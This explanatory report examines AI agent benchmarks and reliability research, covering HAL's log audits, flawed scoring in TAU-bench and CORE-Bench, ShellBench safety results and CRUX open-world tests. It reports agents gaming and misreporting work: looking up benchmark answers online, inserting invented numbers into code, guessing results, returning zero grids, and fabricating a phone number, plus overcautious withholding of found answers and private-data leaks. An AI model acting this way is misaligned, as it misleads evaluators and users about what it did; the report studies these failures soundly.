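STeP's developers wrote its shortcuts by hand, but by 2025 agents were finding shortcuts on their own. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this in HAL's logs by running Docent on 1,634 rollouts from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench Hard. Docent uses a language model to search logs for behaviour that researchers have described in writing.

On AssistantBench, agents came across the answer to their task online in eight known cases. One task was to find the closest place to eat near a Connecticut park at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the exact question in a dataset on the website Hugging Face, with the answer "McDonald's", and then searched for the restaurant's opening hours to confirm it. In another case the same model noticed the benchmark but kept searching for the answer elsewhere, and GPT-4.1 found an answer but decided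 not to use it. The eight cases therefore can't have raised scores by much.

Other agents made up results. On CORE-Bench Hard, DeepSeek V3 ran into errors, so it edited the code it was meant to rerun and inserted invented numbers. OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't complete a simulation that compared two scheduling methods, so it guessed the outcome from how such methods usually behave. On SciCode, Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a grid of zeros instead of doing the calculation.

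These examples prove that the behaviour occurs, but the paper doesn't count how often it earned credit. The group checked samples of Docent's findings by hand and judged 87% to 100% of them correct, but those samples covered other behaviour, such as breaking instructions, rather than cheating. The group also didn't measure how many cases Docent missed.

The most damaging discovery was a leak in a scaffold from TAU-bench's official code. The scaffold gives the model a few worked examples before each task, and the file of examples included real tasks from the test. HAL's team found the leak with Docent, one of the tools that have made it much cheaper to inspect agents, but only after spending about $1,000 on runs with the scaffold. The team threw out the results.

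### When the scoring rule is wrong

A holdout set is no help if the scoring rule accepts bad work. Daniel Kang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a short talk, gives an example from TAU-bench. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a ticket and refund it, but the ticket is non-refundable, so the agent should check the booking and refuse. An agent that stops at once without doing anything also gives no refund, and the benchmark marks it correct. According to Kang, this do-nothing agent outscored o4-mini at high reasoning effort. (The written summary of the talk names o3-mini instead.)

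Kang's other examples suggest that the problem is widespread. KernelBench tests whether AI can write kernels, the small programs that run computations on graphics chips. Its checks pass some faulty kernels, such as those that work only for inputs of a certain shape. The company Sakana AI used KernelBench to assess kernels its AI had written, and 31% of those that passed were wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, correcting the scoring changed the rank of about 24% of the leaderboard's entries.

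This evidence is only partly independent of the Princeton group, because Kang co-wrote the HAL paper and Kapoor co-wrote the research behind the talk. Still, anyone can check the result by running the do-nothing agent. The result is also a problem for HAL, which includes TAU-bench's airline tasks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a newer version of the benchmark addresses several known problems with its tasks and scoring, and they plan to switch to it. Until they do, removing the leaky scaffold fixes only part of HAL's problem with TAU-bench.

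Faults in a test can also make agents look worse than they are. On the three benchmarks whose logs the HAL team studied, agents ran into an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The team couldn't tell how many of those tasks the agents would otherwise have completed. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed it so strictly that it withheld answers it had already found.

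### Secret tests and open science

Kapoor and colleagues advise benchmark developers to consider keeping their holdout sets secret, since agent developers can tailor an agent to any test they can see. The AssistantBench cases support this advice, because an agent can't look up answers that haven't been published. AssistantBench and GAIA both have private test sets for their official leaderboards, but HAL ran the public versions.

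Outsiders found most of the errors described in this section because they could read the code or the logs. The Princeton group found the Pittsburgh mistake in logs that STeP's developers had shared, and LATS's incomplete tests in its public code. If TAU-bench's tasks and scoring had been secret, people might have mistaken the high score of an agent that does nothing for skill.

A benchmark can keep its tasks and answers secret while publishing its scoring code, some sample tasks and each agent's result on each task. Ndzomga calls for benchmarks to publish task-by-task results in a simple file, and could study shorter tests only because HAL and Terminal-Bench publish theirs. Such a file doesn't have to reveal what the tasks are, but it wouldn't have exposed the Pittsburgh mistake, because the result was recorded as a success. To find errors like that, someone has to read the full logs. An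 outside auditor could do this while the test is in use, or the public could once the developers have retired it.

Replacing retired tests costs money. Benchmark developers also can't keep every test secret on their own, because testing a model that runs on a company's servers requires sending that company every task.

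## Do rising scores show that agents are ready for use?

The best-known products built on AI agents were doing badly in July 2024. The Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin, two gadgets marketed as a way to make people less dependent on their phones, were slow and unreliable. Devin, an "AI software engineer" announced four months earlier with great hype, had a waiting list and had received a scathing video review. Kapoor and Narayanan describe these failures in *New paper*.

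They blamed the failures partly on a gap between capability and reliability. Language models could already do many of the jobs people want an assistant for, but not reliably enough to make a good product. The two authors were still "cautiously optimistic" about research on agents, because researchers usually shared their code and data, which makes errors easier to spot, and because products based on misleading tests would soon fail.

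### How small errors add up

Their example was an agent that books flights and needs dozens of calls to a language model. If each call independently has a 2% chance of going wrong, the chance that 50 calls all go right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For 100 calls, it is about 13%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. An agent that misreads an instruction may make ten bad calls in a row. If errors cluster like this, the same 2% error rate leaves more runs with no errors.

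It also assumes that a single error ruins the task, which is the bigger problem. In HAL's 2025 logs, agents had at least one failed tool call on almost every SciCode and CORE-Bench task, including the ones they solved. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that fixed an error partway through a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. If the flight-booking agent fixes 90% of its errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.2% per call, and its chance of success over 50 calls rises to about 90%.

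HAL's figures are correlations, and errors may simply be easier to fix on easier tasks. But the figures show that the 36% is too pessimistic for work an agent can check and redo. The 36% is a better guide to actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying for a ticket.

### What an accuracy score hides

A web benchmark gives the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while trying. HAL's logs contain harmful mistakes too, including agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. A company choosing an agent would want to know which kind of failure to expect.

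Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the aspects of reliability that accuracy leaves out. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
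| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Faulty tools, altered data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

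Agents with equal accuracy can differ in outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the metric averages this over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task scores 0.04.

Given five tries at each task, the second agent succeeds at least once on 99% of them (1 − 0.4⁵), but succeeds all five times on only 8% (0.6⁵). Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of tries. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run tests and keep the version that works, while pass^k matters more to an airline whose agent handles each customer once.

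Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA's 165 public tasks and the 26 airline tasks in TAU-bench that earlier researchers had found free of errors. They ran each agent five times on every task, then tested it with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed 20% of the time.

Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on TAU-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well but could still fail when a request was reworded. Calibration improved, but discrimination got worse on GAIA for some of the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

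The overall score makes progress look somewhat slower than it was. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so those had little room to rise. It also falls when an agent reaches the right answer by a different route each time, which many users wouldn't mind. The group left out safety for a good reason, since an average could hide a rare disaster, but recent models broke far fewer rules, and the overall score misses that improvement, which was one of the clearest.

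Sufficiently capable models might also become reliable without any special effort. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested five OpenAI models on a corrected version of CORE-Bench. The more accurate models were also more consistent, although the consistency formula partly guarantees this, since an agent that succeeds on 93% of its attempts can't score below 0.74. But predictability was very poor. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and none was clearly better than chance at telling its successes from its failures.

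### Correct answers, unsafe steps

Much stronger models were available by November 2026, but they still made mistakes that a check of the final answer would miss. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or booking a clinic appointment, in 53,100 runs. An AI judge graded most runs for correctness and safety. In the clinic task, the agent needs a private calendar entry to choose a time but must not reveal the entry in its reply.

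Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. Agents with higher scores weren't always safer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-best pass rate but failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs, compared with 9.4% for the leader, GPT-6 Astra.

The 9.9% shouldn't be read as a rate of real harm. Some of the safety criteria partly measure completeness. For example, one requires a plan for collecting a child from school, so an answer that doesn't mention the child fails it. The judge was also too strict in a small check, where human graders agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had recorded. But other failures look serious. In a task about freight bills, 40% of the answers recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

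A smaller study by the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) had a similar result. It tested three agents for data leaks in 12 ordinary work tasks, and no agent was both fully correct and fully safe on every task.

ShellBench results also show how much consistency still matters. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts. With three tries at each task, it passed 75.1% of tasks at least once and 48.8% all three times. If every task had been equally hard, those figures would have been about 95% and 24%, so many of its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. This is better for users than random failure, because they can learn which tasks to do themselves. But on about a quarter of tasks, the agent passed some tries and failed others, so a user who ran it once could have gotten either result.

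### When the score is too low

In one ShellBench task, the agent had to find a restaurant that suited every guest and name the files that supported its choice. It picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs but passed only 152, mostly because it left out some of the files. The pass rate therefore understates how often the agent would have satisfied someone who only needed a restaurant.

CORE-Bench, the Princeton group's own benchmark, also understated what an agent could do. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42.2% with the group's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to 77.8% when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the model in Claude Code. The score reached 95.5% after the group checked the answers by hand, according to Princeton University's leaderboard.

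*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains the second jump. The group had marked eight correct answers as wrong, some because of tiny rounding differences, and it removed a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer online. The published figures are consistent only if the agent had originally received credit for that impossible task. When the group built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to reveal such faults.

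The first jump is harder to explain. Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier model, did better with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. The group suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weak models but hindered strong ones.

By June 2026 Nadgir and colleagues had found errors in 15 of the benchmark's 45 tasks and possible shortcuts in 20, so the old scores could be too high or too low. On their corrected set of 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. The newer Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks with CORE-Agent. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with CORE-Agent and 94.9% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

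A poor match between model and scaffold can greatly lower a score, but the near-doubling of Opus 4.5's score is weak evidence of how much Claude Code helps in general. In ShellBench, the five scaffolds' average scores ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%, although some models did much worse in one scaffold than in the others.

The best agents also did well on 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, fields the original benchmark didn't cover. "AI Agents That Matter" had recommended this kind of holdout set, and the agents' results on it suggest that overfitting probably doesn't explain most of their success.

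Benchmarks usually leave out human help too, because nobody can stand by to assist with hundreds of tasks. In ordinary use, a person can solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block bots) or tell the agent that it has misunderstood. Nadgir and colleagues measured the value of people and agents working together in a small randomised experiment. Five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, half with an agent and half without AI.

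Working alone took about 2.1 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 solo sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the others did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did everything itself after the initial setup. But the five participants were study authors, and there was no independent answer key to check the results against, so the experiment is better evidence about speed than about quality.

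### One long task instead of hundreds of short ones

A benchmark task needs a precise goal and an automatic check. AI companies can train their models on this kind of task, so benchmark scores may rise faster than the ability to do messier work. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, proposes supplementing benchmarks with evaluations in which an agent attempts a long, real-world task and researchers study a few runs closely. People can step in when the agent gets stuck on something incidental. The team runs these evaluations through a project called CRUX.

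CRUX's first task was to publish an iPhone app. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw, took 45 minutes to build a simple app for breathing exercises, write a privacy policy and submit the app to Apple. Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help once, when it couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which the researchers didn't notice until later. The experiment cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 of that building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied.

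A single run may be enough for an early warning because it can show that something is possible, even though it can't show how often an agent would succeed. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it because spammers could use the same method to submit thousands of apps.

The CRUX team's next published test, on AI research, had a much less impressive outcome. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model calls. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they had been submitted to NeurIPS,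 a leading AI conference.

The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering unaided, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented computers, but their research judgment was poor. One tried six approaches and gave up on all six within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that the method it was looking for didn't exist. Both agents had AI reviewers that kept finding serious flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent spent half of its budget for model calls. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had similar problems, except that it used up its money in just over two days.

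The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions with their own approach. No human researcher tried the questions in six days, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the time limit. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. It helps that they published the reviews and many of the logs, but two questions and five runs, two of them pilots, are too few for a general conclusion about whether AI can do research. The runs are decent evidence that these models, which newer ones have since overtaken, could do the engineering for a research project but could not run one.

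### What has happened in use

AI assistants have since done far better than the failed products of 2024. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers widely use coding assistants despite the tools' imperfect reliability. Assistants for everyday errands are attracting users too. Koc and colleagues cite Meta, which reported in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up its assistant Muse within six weeks of launch. Users often connected it to their email and calendars. People can set up a product and then abandon it, so the figure is better evidence of demand than of success.

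Code that passes its tests isn't always useful software. Kapoor and colleagues say that project maintainers don't accept most of the SWE-bench solutions that pass. They also describe how Carlini had Claude build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but users complained that it failed on "hello world", a very simple test program, without extra setup. Software also has to be reliable and easy to maintain, qualities that are hard to specify in a test.

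The group's distinction between automation and augmentation helps to explain why coding assistants caught on. The group argues in *Key Findings*, its summary of the reliability results, that moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews the output, as programmers can. A 10% rate of unpredictable failure could rule out an agent that issues refunds with nobody checking for mistakes.

Critics can fairly say that the group has underestimated agents. CORE-Bench went from hard to solved in little over a year. Before the shadow evaluations, 9 of 11 CRUX collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents fixed every error except one. An unreliable agent can also matter a great deal if people can easily check its work. Kirgis and colleagues themselves concede that AI could speed up AI research without the open-ended skills they tested.

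The disagreement is sharper over the group's wider thesis. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts the gap between capability and reliability and expects slow adoption in safety-critical areas, but calls the view of AI as just another tool "deeply wrong". She is right that the gap and slow adoption don't settle whether AI is just another tool. Agents' unreliability is a good reason to expect delays before people let them work unsupervised, but it is very little evidence about whether people could control much more capable agents.
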